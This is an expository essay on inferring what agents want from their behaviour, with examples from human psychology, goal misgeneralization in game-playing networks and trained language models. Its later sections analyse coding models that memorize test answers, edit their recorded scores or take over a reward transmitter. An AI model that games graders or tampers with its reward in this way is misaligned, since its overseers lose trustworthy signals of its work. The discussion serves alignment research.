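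Approval Reward would also affect which desires people consider their own. Suppose a man sometimes wants to read in bed and sometimes wants to go for a walk alone. If his friends admire people who spend time outdoors, he will probably regard walking as what he really wants and reading as a bad habit. If they admire well-read people instead, he will probably regard reading as what he really wants and blame the walks on restlessness. Byrnes expects this division between desires to predict what the man uses willpower to do and how he would change himself if he could.

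According to Byrnes, when the man thinks about himself reading, he pictures himself partly as others would see him, so the thought feels good if they would admire his reading. He comes to regard a desire as his own if it feels good when he thinks about himself this way. Byrnes doesn't think this is simply self-deception.

The theory is speculative, and the current version of its paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. Byrnes says scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons that would track whether someone is a friend or an enemy, and the figure of 10,000 is a guess.

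If Byrnes is right, approval helps to form reflective values, because people feel better thinking about themselves when they see something others would admire. But approval can shape a person's values without being her goal. Suppose Nadia learned to value generosity from friends who admired it, and now works among people who mock it. If her goal is approval, we would expect her to stop giving, and to willingly take a drug that made her despise generosity too. If she now cares about helping people, she may find it harder to give, but she would refuse the drug.

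Under Byrnes's theory, Nadia may keep imagining her old friends' reactions, or she may come to admire her new colleagues and gradually change her mind about generosity. An AI that treated approval as a mere distortion would have trouble deciding which of her values to keep, because approval may have influenced nearly all of them. Informed reflection would let her decide for herself. If she learned that she had taken up a cause only because someone she admired supported it, she might drop the cause, or find that she now cared about it anyway.

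### A secret donor

Suppose Nadia also receives ten requests that she can answer with an untraceable payment. She gives every time and tells nobody. Counting the ten public gifts, she has given 20 times out of 20.

| Goal | g(U), bits |
|---|---|
| Help people in need | 20 |
| Be thought well of by colleagues, if secret gifts don't reduce public ones | 10 |
| Be thought well of by colleagues, if each secret gift costs her a public one | 0.8 |
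| Be thought well of by an observer who sees every gift | 20 |

If Nadia has plenty of money, her secret gifts don't affect her colleagues' opinion, and any baseline policy that makes all ten public gifts does equally well. If each secret gift uses money that could have gone to another public one, the ten secret gifts cancel out all the approval she gained, and 59% of baseline policies do at least as well.

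Secret giving therefore favours helping over approval by 10 to 19 bits, which may not be enough. If a full description of Nadia's values is 100 bits longer than the approval goal and each secret gift adds one bit of evidence, she would have to give in secret more than 100 times before the longer goal became more probable, though hypothetical requests also count towards that total.

The comparison assumes that Nadia doesn't expect anyone to find out. People often admire secret generosity more than public generosity once they discover it. If a discovered secret gift earned 50 times as much approval as a public one, secrecy would earn more approval on average whenever the chance of discovery was above one in 50. The observer should therefore give weight to situations in which she is sure that nobody will know. Byrnes thinks that even then, imagined disapproval can influence people, much as someone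 might feel anxious sitting on a securely sealed box with a giant spider inside.

The goal of winning approval from an imagined observer who sees everything explains Nadia's behaviour perfectly, but a program for this goal needs a source for the observer's opinions. It could read them from Nadia's brain by measuring the pride she feels when she imagines being admired. This might be short to describe, but the goal would then be a kind of pleasure, which she could get without giving anything away. If she would refuse a pill that made her feel just as proud while she kept her money, her g for this goal falls.

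The program could instead list the observer's standards. If the observer approves of helping people in need, the program has to define helping and need, and then add an observer who approves of such help. The program should therefore be longer than one that specifies only the goal of helping, without fitting the human's behaviour any better.

A shorter version would use what Nadia's real colleagues would think of her if they knew everything she did. The program could still refer to their brains for most of the standards, but it would also have to work out how they would react to facts they never learn. If this takes fewer than 10 extra bits, the informed version beats ordinary approval after ten secret gifts. It may also be much shorter than a full description of Nadia's values, which makes it a serious alternative explanation of her behavior.

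To tell the approval goal apart from Nadia's own values, the observer has to look at cases where she and her colleagues disagree. Suppose she secretly sends money to prisoners who her colleagues think deserve nothing. The gifts fit the goal of helping people, but would lower her colleagues' opinion of her if they knew. Choosing a different audience, such as prison reformers, could make the approval goal fit the gifts, but Nadia will disagree with them about something else, and each correction makes the description longer. If the audience were Nadia herself after careful and informed thought, its approval would match her reflective values.

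## People who act against what they endorse

Nadia's secret gifts serve a value she endorses. Paul smokes and wants to quit, so much of what he does serves a desire he would rather not have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a smoker like him to warn that a model could predict his behaviour well and still be wrong about what he values.

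### Scoring a smoker

In a typical week, Paul makes 100 yes-or-no choices that affect his health. Sixty are chances to smoke, and he takes 50 of them. The other 40 are choices such as whether to take the stairs or whether to go to bed on time, and he makes the healthy choice in 30. Baseline policies choose yes or no with equal probability each time.

An observer compares three goals. "Get nicotine" applies only to the 60 chances to smoke, and "be healthy" applies to all 100 choices. The third, a mixed goal, is to smoke at every chance and make the healthy choice otherwise. The goals' description lengths are invented.

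| Goal | K(U), bits | Choices that fit | g after one week | Combined score after one week | Combined score after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get nicotine | 20 | 50 of 60 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 194 |
| Be healthy | 40 | 40 of 100 | 0.0 | −40.0 | −40 |
| Get nicotine, otherwise be healthy | 55 | 80 of 100 | 30.7 | −24.3 | 228 |

About 98% of baseline policies make at least 40 healthy choices out of 100, so Paul gets almost no credit for making 40. However long he is watched, g for health stays near zero as long as he makes the healthy choice less than half the time, while g for nicotine grows by about 21 bits a week. Even a perfect record on stairs and bedtimes would only bring him to 50 healthy choices, and 54% of baseline policies make at least that many.

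The mixed goal starts out less probable than the nicotine goal because it takes longer to describe, but it fits more of what Paul does and becomes the more probable of the two within ten weeks. It is also the more worrying mistake, because an AI that acted on it would encourage Paul to take the stairs while also keeping him supplied with cigarettes.

### Wanting not to want a cigarette

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to have or do something, such as to smoke a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's *unwilling addict* wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. A *wanton* addict has the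 same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

The two addicts may take the drug equally often. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the unwilling addict acts on one of her desires whether or not she takes it.

It is also hard to say why a second-order desire should have more authority than a first-order one. Paul might wish he could stop worrying about quitting and enjoy his cigarettes, which would be a third-order desire, and there could be a fourth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first responded to this regress by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments", and later to her being satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness about them. Paul is plainly not satisfied with his craving, but someone who only counted his cigarettes wouldn't know that.

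Second-order desires can affect behaviour when people have a chance to change what they want. Suppose in some worlds each week begins with the offer of a pill that removes the desire to smoke, and nobody who takes it smokes that week. Paul would take the pill. If these worlds have 60% of the weight, his g for a week falls to about 1 bit for nicotine and 2 bits for the mixed goal, because many baseline policies refuse the pill and keep smoking.

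His g for health rises only to about 3 bits because taking the pill is a single choice that half of all baseline policies also make. The pill therefore counts heavily against the two goals that include smoking but is only weak evidence for the one Paul endorses. After one week, the nicotine goal would still have the highest combined score because its description is the shortest.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

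Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, explained addiction without any conflict between desires. They argued that even strong addictions usually result from a consistent plan to maximize a single, stable utility function. In their model, a person's utility at any moment is

u(y, c, S), where dS/dt = c − δS.

Here c is how much he smokes, y is everything else he consumes, and S is a stock that past smoking builds up and that fades at rate δ. (The full model also lets him spend money to change the stock.) A larger stock makes him worse off but makes the next cigarette more valuable to him. He is addicted if smoking more now leads him to smoke more later. He foresees this effect and takes it into account.

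Such a person can sincerely say that he wants to quit. Suppose quitting would cause Paul 50 units of misery immediately and then bring him 1 unit of benefit every month, and he values each month 3% less than the one before. The future benefits are worth about 32 units to him today, so he keeps smoking. If a clinic could reduce the misery to less than 32 units, he would quit. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They interpret failed attempts to quit as experiments with different ways of quitting.

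Some evidence suggests that smokers think ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34%. People who ignored the distant future would have had little reason to respond to the report.

If this theory is right, Paul serves very well a single goal that gives weight to both cigarettes and health, and an observer who inferred that goal would be right. An AI acting on that goal would look for a less painful way to quit and let him smoke until it found one.

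Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, used tax increases that US states had enacted but not yet brought into force to test whether smokers look ahead. Cigarette consumption fell once a tax increase had been announced, as the theory of rational addiction predicts. But Gruber and Koszegi also showed that smokers whose preferences change as a cigarette gets closer in time would respond in the same way. If smokers harm themselves by acting against their own long-term preferences, the best tax is at least a dollar per pack higher than under rational addiction.

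### Putting money at risk to quit

A common model of such changing preferences is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + d. Suppose a cigarette is worth 10 to Paul when he smokes it, and resisting it is worth 15 a day later. A week beforehand, the cigarette is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to him and resisting is worth 15/9 = 1.67, so he plans to resist. When he can smoke it, the cigarette is worth 10 and resisting only 15/2 = 7.5, so he smokes.

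If Paul knows this about himself, he has a reason to put a penalty on his future smoking. A rational addict has no such reason, because he expects to carry out his plan anyway, so a penalty on one of his options can't improve the plan.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested whether smokers would accept such a penalty. Their trial included 2,000 smokers on Mindanao in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Customers then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's money to charity.

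Eighty-three people, or 11%, signed up. They put in an average of about 550 pesos (then worth $11), roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Two thirds of them failed the test and lost their money.

After a year, the researchers gave a surprise test with no deposits at stake. About 9% to 15% of the control group passed, and the pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among people who had been offered the account. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who didn't take the test. These estimates are only about twice their standard errors, and about four in ten people in the largest wave of the trial weren't tested. Karlan was also president of a company that offers commitment contracts online.

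The trial is evidence that rational addiction does not describe everyone, but people may have signed up for reasons other than controlling their future behaviour. Most were also offered weekly visits from a deposit collector. Of those offered the account with visits, 12% signed up, compared with 4% of those offered it without them. The visits may have been convenient or provided social pressure to quit. One man said he had first signed up to save for his wife's medicine. However, people who already tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke were more likely to sign up, as one would expect if they wanted to control their future behaviour. This difference was not clearly significant once the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

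Refusing a contract is weak evidence that someone is content to smoke. About 72% of the smokers who were offered one said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, and most of them didn't sign. Some may have distrusted the bank. Others may have wrongly expected to quit without help and so seen no need for a penalty.

The inference rule handles these contracts badly. A smoker who signs and fails has less money and still smokes. If her goal is to stop smoking without losing her savings, she has done worse than if she had never signed, so the attempt lowers her g for that goal. Giné and colleagues note that failed attempts can make people more likely to quit eventually, which would offset some of this loss. But only 7 of the 54 people who failed at six months passed at twelve.

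### Inferring preferences when people give in to temptation

An observer could instead allow for temptation when inferring what someone wants. Evans and colleagues did this by specifying a range of possible agents. Each agent has a utility function, beliefs about the world, a degree of hyperbolic discounting and a tendency to choose at random. Some agents are *naive* and expect to stick to their plans, while others are *sophisticated* and foresee that they will give in. Given a sequence of actions a, the probability of an agent θ is

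P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ).

The first factor on the right is the chance that such an agent would act this way, and the second is how plausible the agent was beforehand. The probability of a given preference is the sum of the probabilities of all the agents that have it.

In one of their examples, Alice passes up the nearest doughnut shop and heads for a vegetarian café. On the way she passes another branch of the doughnut shop and goes in. She could have had a doughnut sooner if she had wanted one from the start, so her route makes more sense if she is naive and prefers the café when both places are some distance away.

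A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much an observer can learn from Alice's route. Suppose she values a doughnut at 10 and the café at U, and divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps to reach it. At the start, the nearest doughnut is 2 steps away and the café is 5. She heads for the café, so U/6 must be greater than 10/3, and U must be greater than 20. At the second doughnut shop, the café is still 2 steps away. She stops for a doughnut, so 10 must be greater than U/3, and U must be less than 30. She therefore values the café two to three times as much as a doughnut, even though she ate the doughnut.

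Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which one person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as random error. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

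False beliefs can produce the same behaviour as temptation. If Beth detours past a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was shut. When people didn't know how much the agent knew, they suggested explanations like this more often than temptation. The model can represent both explanations, and more evidence about what Beth knew would help decide between them.

These results are modest. A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and the choices involved a few restaurants on a small grid. The researchers also judged inferences by how well they matched people's judgements, a standard they hoped later work would replace. Most importantly, they had decided beforehand that hyperbolic discounting was a bias and not part of what the person wanted, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said observers need.

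### Which mistakes the rule can absorb

The 2022 proposal accounts for biases with a lower g instead of listing them. An online summary of Kosoy's protocol likewise says that a utility function containing someone's biases is likely to be more complex than one containing only her values.

This works for scattered mistakes, though only just, as with Marta's two exceptions. Suppose Paul does what he would endorse in 900 of 1,000 choices from all areas of his life. In the other 100, he makes unrelated mistakes, such as forgetting an appointment or misreading a label. With a coin-tossing baseline, his g for the goal he endorses is about 535 bits. Writing all 100 mistakes into the goal would raise g to 1,000 bits, a gain of 465. But a program needs about 464 bits to list which choices are exceptions and about 10 more to state how many there are, so the goal without the exceptions stays ahead by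 about 9 bits.

Now suppose all 100 mistakes happen when somebody offers Paul a cigarette. Instead of listing them, the program can use the rule "except accept every cigarette", which might take 20 bits. g still rises by 465 bits, so the goal that includes smoking scores 445 bits higher than the one that doesn't. If Paul made no other mistakes, just three lapses in 1,000 choices would raise g by 27 bits, enough to make the exception worth adding.

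Many human biases can be described briefly. In the program that Evans and colleagues used, hyperbolic discounting is a single fraction in an otherwise ordinary planner. Describing all of a person's biases could still take a very long program, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued. But the rule doesn't have to include every bias in the goal. The goal can include any habit that raises g by more than it lengthens the description, and leave out rarer or more complicated mistakes.

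A baseline that favours simple policies would remove most of this advantage. The policy "do what Paul endorses, but accept every cigarette" is only about 20 bits longer than "do what Paul endorses". Adding the exception therefore raises the upper limit on g by about 20 bits, but it also lengthens the description by about 20 bits. These changes roughly cancel, so the goal Paul endorses would not clearly win, and small details of the programming language could decide the result.

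Counting the planner's length separately doesn't determine whether someone smokes because their planner gives in to temptation or because their goal includes smoking. If the two descriptions need 20 bits each, the explanations are equally long and predict the same behaviour.

Giving more weight to description length would keep Paul's smoking out of the goal, but with the coin-tossing baseline each bit of length would have to count for more than 23 bits of performance. Such a heavy penalty would also remove many things people care about. Marta's bicycle rides are a regular exception to taking the fastest way to work, as Paul's cigarettes are to looking after his health. If the two exceptions were equally common and short to describe, any weight that removed his cigarettes would also remove her rides. The rule gives no special weight to the fact that Marta would be sorry to give up her rides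 while Paul would be glad to be rid of his cigarettes.

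## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers studying a program that plays a video game know what its training rewarded, and they can rearrange the game and see where the program goes to check what goal it learned. An observer who says what Paul really wants can't check by rebuilding his world and running his week again.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game from the screen image. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, beside a wall.

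The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward was correctly specified, since the agent earned points only by collecting the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to illustrate that a perfectly specified reward does not prevent such failures.

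A player who can't see the coin will still sometimes bump into it. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such a player would reach the end without getting the coin. Their agent missed the coin this way less often, so it was apparently still somewhat attracted to the coin.

When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

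Later work showed that 2% is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a mouse to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests needed a similar share, while a maze in which the cheese was usually on a dish needed only about 1%.

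They think this happens because training rarely finds the best policy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese has moved in 1% of levels. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the average score by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour practice levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, those will tend to be levels where the cheese has moved. All the methods worked in the corner maze when the cheese had moved in only 1% of levels. But in the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results.

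### Scoring the two goals

In an invented example, suppose that a baseline policy has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the coin in any level, and the same chance of reaching the end. Suppose also that an agent like this plays ten ordinary levels and reaches the coin at the end of each. Its g is 100 bits for both "reach the coin" and "reach the end", so the shorter goal has the better combined score.

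Now the agent plays ten levels in which the coin has moved. It reaches the end in eight and runs into the coin in two, which stops the level. Its g is 74.5 bits for reaching the end and 14.5 bits for reaching the coin. The rule therefore attributes "reach the end" to the agent unless that goal takes over 60 bits more to describe than "reach the coin".

If the observer mixes these ten levels with 490 ordinary ones, making them 2% of the total, the margin grows to 99 bits. A policy allowed to miss eight of the 500 levels can qualify in far more ways than one allowed to miss only two. A small share of altered levels can thus be enough for the observer, as it was for training, if the environment distribution includes them.

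Which goal is shorter depends on the utility function's input. If a history lists positions, a program for "reach the end" compares one coordinate with the width of the level. A program for "reach the coin" has to compare the character's position with the coin's, which probably takes a few more bits. If a history lists objects and events, "reach the coin" may be shorter, because "coin collected" could be a single entry, while a program for "reach the end" has to compute where the level ends from the walls.

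If a history contains only pixels, a program that rewards reaching the coin has to recognize the coin against changing scenery and detect when the character touches it. A program that rewards reaching the end of the level has to recognize the last wall or add up how far the character has moved. Either program could be shorter, and nobody seems to have written both and compared their lengths.

An observer who used the list of objects and saw only ordinary levels would wrongly conclude that the agent had the goal its designers wanted, which was to reach the coin.

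Description length also does little to predict which goal a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to prefer goals that rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback, but what counts as simple for a network varies. In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a different set of maze-playing agents. "Get yellow things" and "get lines" look about equally short, so description length could not have predicted either result.

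### A correct description of an unwanted goal

"Reach the end" still doesn't quite describe the CoinRun agent's goal, which might have been to reach the wall or simply to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through each time, continuing to move right. If, each time, half of the baseline policies that reach the wall would stop there, these 114 choices provide 114 bits of evidence for "move right".

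One part of the network, the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. An observer who looked only at the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stay at the wall.

"Move right" is a short goal that describes most of the agent's behavior, including in a situation it had never encountered. The description isn't wrong just because the designers wanted a different goal. An inference rule that returned "reach the coin" would have wrongly indicated that their training had worked.

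Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans, who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants, although evolution selected for fitness. If the comparison holds, saying that people's goal is fitness is like saying that the agent's goal is to reach the coin, because both confuse what the selection or training process favoured with the goal it produced.

The CoinRun agent has no considered opinion about coins, so the comparison does not extend to Paul's cigarettes. Experiments with such agents can test whether the rule predicts behaviour in new situations, but not whether it identifies the goals a person would endorse.

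A single short goal can be too simple to describe even these agents' behavior. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of Langosco's networks, which had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. A goal that specified when the network goes to the cheese would fit its behavior better but take longer to describe.

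### Agents and devices

One may doubt that "move right" is a goal at all. It could be a blind habit, like Marta's brother's daily tram. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to decide. A *device* follows a rule that turns inputs directly into actions, while an *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal. They start with even odds and compare how well each kind of description predicts the observed behaviour:

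P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

In the general theory, a goal whose description is L bits long can get a prior weight of 2^(−L), which penalizes length in the same way as the combined score.

The experimenters tested the idea in a small grid with four coloured balloons. A device reacted to its last move and whatever was in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons but made some mistakes. They chose the movements themselves. Their results, converted to bits, were as follows.

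| Movement | Better description | Advantage, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 28 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 10 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | 17 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | Agent, if its goal can change | 49 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 4 |

The inefficient route scored higher than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach, so a device was unlikely to reach it even clumsily. A character that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but the available goals did not include "avoid walls".

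Langosco and colleagues applied this measure to paths they generated to imitate different failures. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 7% for a path that wandered until it happened on a memorized route. The measure can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, at least in a simple grid. But both experiments gave every candidate goal the same prior weight, so neither tested the preference for short goals. Langosco and colleagues didn't compute the measure for the CoinRun network, and they warn that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

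### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed a measure that gives degrees instead of a choice between agent and device. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, as the improvement in predicting a system's actions that comes from assuming it pursues a goal U. For a single choice among n actions,

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)].

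The policy π_β picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). It acts at random when β is zero and nearly always takes the best action when β is large.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, while a blind guess gives it 0.5. The best prediction improves the average log probability by 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the improvement is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

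A mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting cheese, because β can be negative. This brings back the problem of reversed signs, which the combined score avoids. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

In Cliff World, a grid of 40 squares, a character must reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. Its MEG score fell towards zero as more of its moves became random. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four also lowered the score for the true reward, because more policies could do well. But the score stayed high when a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the moves. The character always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did.

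The search thus ranked a narrower goal above the one for which the character's policy was optimal. It had no length penalty, and to keep out contrived goals it considered only the character's position, not its actions. On ordinary CoinRun levels, this wouldn't distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end", since both reward the same states and would have the same MEG.

### Tests on trained networks

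Brown and Young attributed goals to 108 trained networks. Each had learned to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and most had then learned to reach another. The researchers offered every network all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that it had never seen. They gave each object a score s and assumed that a network would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

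Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Most of the information in 276 separate preferences could therefore be summarised with 24 scores, which is good evidence that these networks have something like goals outside their training levels. Networks also continued to favour features of their first goal after learning the second, so it would often have been wrong to assume that a network's goal was whatever its latest training rewarded.

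Language models can also be drawn to irrelevant objects. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to walk to a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. The model may have something like a weak preference for keys, or it may expect keys to be useful. We can't tell which from its movements alone.

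Arghal and colleagues also point out that an agent may have the goal but fail because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow. A clumsy model that does its best at building a tower can then get the maximum score. The performance score g doesn't adjust for ability, so it would give the same model a lower score.

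*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, some goal attributions are better than others, since "move right" predicted that the CoinRun agent would go through the wall and "reach the coin" did not.

That test was possible because the researchers could build a level in which the goals led to different behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent may learn the wrong goal when two goals lead to the same behaviour during training and differ only later. For example, if an evaluator's judgements determine an AI's reward, the AI may learn to predict those judgements instead of learning to be honest, even if every judgement during training was correct.

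## Language models as maximizers of their training signal

Developers usually train a coding model, a language model that writes and repairs software, in two stages. The model first learns to predict text, including a lot of code. Then it attempts programming tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The *training signal* is the score that drives these updates. The grader may be a set of automatic tests for code, while for conversation it is often a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Training with this second kind of grader is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

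The developers want working software, but the updates depend only on the score. An observer who applied the inference rule to the finished model might find that "get a high score" is a short goal that fits nearly everything the model does. The observer might be right, since a model trained on scores could have come to pursue them.

### Four candidate goals

Say a user asks for a function that sorts a list of names, and the grader runs five tests on it. The *designers' target* is software that does what the user asked. The *outcome the grader rewards* is that the five tests pass. A function that recognizes the five test lists and returns memorized answers would pass them without sorting anything. The *grader's report* is the number the grader records, which the model might also raise by editing the record. Instead of a single goal, the model may have a *learned mixture* of habits, such as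 writing tidy code, agreeing with the user and memorizing test answers when it gets stuck.

| Situation | Working software | Tests pass | High recorded score | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only honest work passes the tests | Works honestly | Works honestly | Works honestly | Works honestly |
| A test demands a wrong answer | Reports the fault | Gives the wrong answer | Gives the wrong answer | Depends on its habits |
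| The model can edit its score | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Edits it | Probably leaves it alone |
| No tests and no grader | Works honestly | Unclear | Unclear | Follows its habits |

"High recorded score" is a signal-defined goal, so its description is short. "Tests pass" is nearly as short, because a program for it can run whatever tests come with the task. The designers' target and the mixture need longer programs, because the first has to infer what each user wanted and the second has to list the habits.

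The grader's report can mean several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that a model aiming at the number used in the update would overwrite that number even if the tests failed and the logged score stayed low. A model could also aim at reward for the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share a reward, or, as *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests, at reward for every model with the same weights. Or it could aim at the return that reinforces a single action:

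G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. If the discount factor γ is 1, the return on every action then equals the reward for the episode, so training can't distinguish the goal of maximizing the return on each action from the goal of maximizing the reward for the whole episode. The two goals also take about equally long to describe. The difference could still matter. Redwood Research thinks seizing power with one action would be nearly impossible, whereas a model that maximized reward over a whole episode could coordinate many actions.

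A goal defined by the training signal also requires a grader. In a world without one, "high recorded score" gives every history the same value, so the model's behaviour there adds nothing to g for that goal. Honest work for users does add to g for the designers' target, even when nobody is grading the work. But a model whose goal is reward might also work honestly in case the request is part of its training, a possibility that Redwood Research takes seriously.

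### The dispute over reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. For example, a robot's owner might send it a reward whenever the tomatoes look healthy. Every reward fits the idea that the owner wants healthy tomatoes, but it also fits the idea that the goal is for the reward to be sent. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second idea. An agent that took it seriously would have a reason to take over the reward transmitter.

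The argument depends on what Cohen and colleagues call "a few assumptions" about an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports their conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy, and quotes Cohen asking whether researchers could build advanced agents that avoid the assumptions. The paper discusses inverse reinforcement learning as one possible remedy but also raises concerns about it.

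The robot has to guess what its past rewards meant, but an outside observer who knows its full policy can check whether the robot would take the transmitter.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward changes a model without necessarily becoming the model's goal. In one example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's computations at those moments are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the button reinforces them. Later, the AI learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and the rubbish would stay on the floor, so an AI whose goal is tidying would leave the button alone.

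Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward a little, but not mainly. In response to the view that a model will naturally come to think about reward, he says that if the AI always tidied a blue room, the goal "make the wall blue" would have coincided with its rewards just as consistently.

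But a high score accompanies reward in every task, unlike blue walls, which accompany it only in that room. Turner himself notes that when an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task could reinforce thoughts about reward, while the skills special to one task are reinforced only there. Redwood Research similarly argues that reward-seeking should be taken seriously because a pattern of thought that applies everywhere gets reinforced more often.

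One weakness of this argument from simplicity is that a model must learn skills such as finding bugs and proving theorems whatever its goal is. A network that pursues a high score may therefore be hardly simpler than one with many useful habits, even if its goal is short. Training would then do little to favour the short goal, even though the inference rule favours it.

The two sides also consider different agents. Cohen and colleagues describe a planner that forms hypotheses about what its rewards mean. Turner later limited his essay to methods that directly reinforce the actions leading to reward, and he accepts that AIXI would maximize reward. He had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Such a model is updated in the way Turner describes, but it can also reason in words about how the grader works, so neither argument establishes what goals it will have.

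### Identical behaviour with different motives

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the *behavioral selection model*, which predicts an AI's motives by asking which ones would cause behaviour in training that keeps those same motives in the finished model. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds that would do well:

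- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or to influence how the deployed model behaves.
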